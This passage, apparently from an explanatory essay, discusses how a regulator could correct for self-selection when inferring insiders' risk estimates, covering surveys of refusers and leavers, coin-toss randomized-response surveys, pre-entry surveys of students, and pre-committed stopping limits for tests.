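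Asking people who refused an offer is probably the quickest way to improve the backward calculation. If the 500 people who stayed away had a median estimate of 4.7%, the regulator could combine their answers with the insiders' and find the pool's median of 1% without assuming a spread. If their median were 0.21%, the same as the insiders', there would be little sign that beliefs about the risk affected who joined. But the employer may have the only list of refusers and may not want to share it. People who gave up a large salary may also have since persuaded themselves that the danger was greater than they first thought.

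People who left can describe what they saw inside, which people who declined to join can't. However, they may have signed confidentiality agreements, and those who agree to an interview may be the angriest. The regulator should try to reach everyone who left in a given period, including those who left for better pay.

Anonymity helps if insiders are hiding what they think, but in a small team a manager might still guess who gave which answer. One solution is to ask employees whether they put the risk above 1% and have each toss a coin in private before answering. They answer yes if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails. If 240 of 400 employees answer yes, about 200 of them did so because of the coin. The other 40 came from the roughly 200 who answered truthfully, so about 20% of the staff put the risk above 1%. Because a yes may have come from the coin, it doesn't reveal that an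 employee is worried. Employees who answer no do reveal that they don't put the risk above 1%, but few would need to hide that. The survey needs about six times as many people to be as precise as a direct question with honest answers.

Neither method helps if the insiders have deceived themselves or never settled on an estimate. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post about AI researchers, argues that someone who gives a probability in a survey may not have a stable belief about the outcome. Asking the same people again a month later would show how much their answers vary by chance.

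Researchers could separate the effect of self-selection from later changes in people's risk estimates by recording those estimates before people join the industry, but this is slow and expensive. If one in twenty doctoral students eventually joins, researchers would have to survey 2,000 students to follow 100 recruits. Students may also give a low estimate if they think a future employer could see it. An independent organization could keep the answers sealed. It could also ask students to list ways the technology might fail, which reduced bias in some laboratory experiments.

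Insiders' private choices, such as the mortgage bankers' home purchases, show what they believe about a risk only where acting on that belief can protect them. Staff at a chemical plant, for example, could choose to live upwind of it. Researchers would need to compare the staff with people of similar income, because even worried staff might live near the plant if housing there were cheap.

Limits fixed in advance make it harder for people to relax a standard without noticing, though they don't correct anyone's estimate. Before a test, engineers could write down how much damage would make them stop. But a cautious limit produces false alarms. If a harmless system exceeds the limit in 5% of tests, engineers who run 20 tests a year have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm each year. After a few false alarms, they will have an honest reason to loosen the limit, and someone who merely wants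 to continue can give the same reason. So the engineers should also decide in advance what evidence would justify changing the limit, and give the final decision to someone who doesn't have to meet the schedule.
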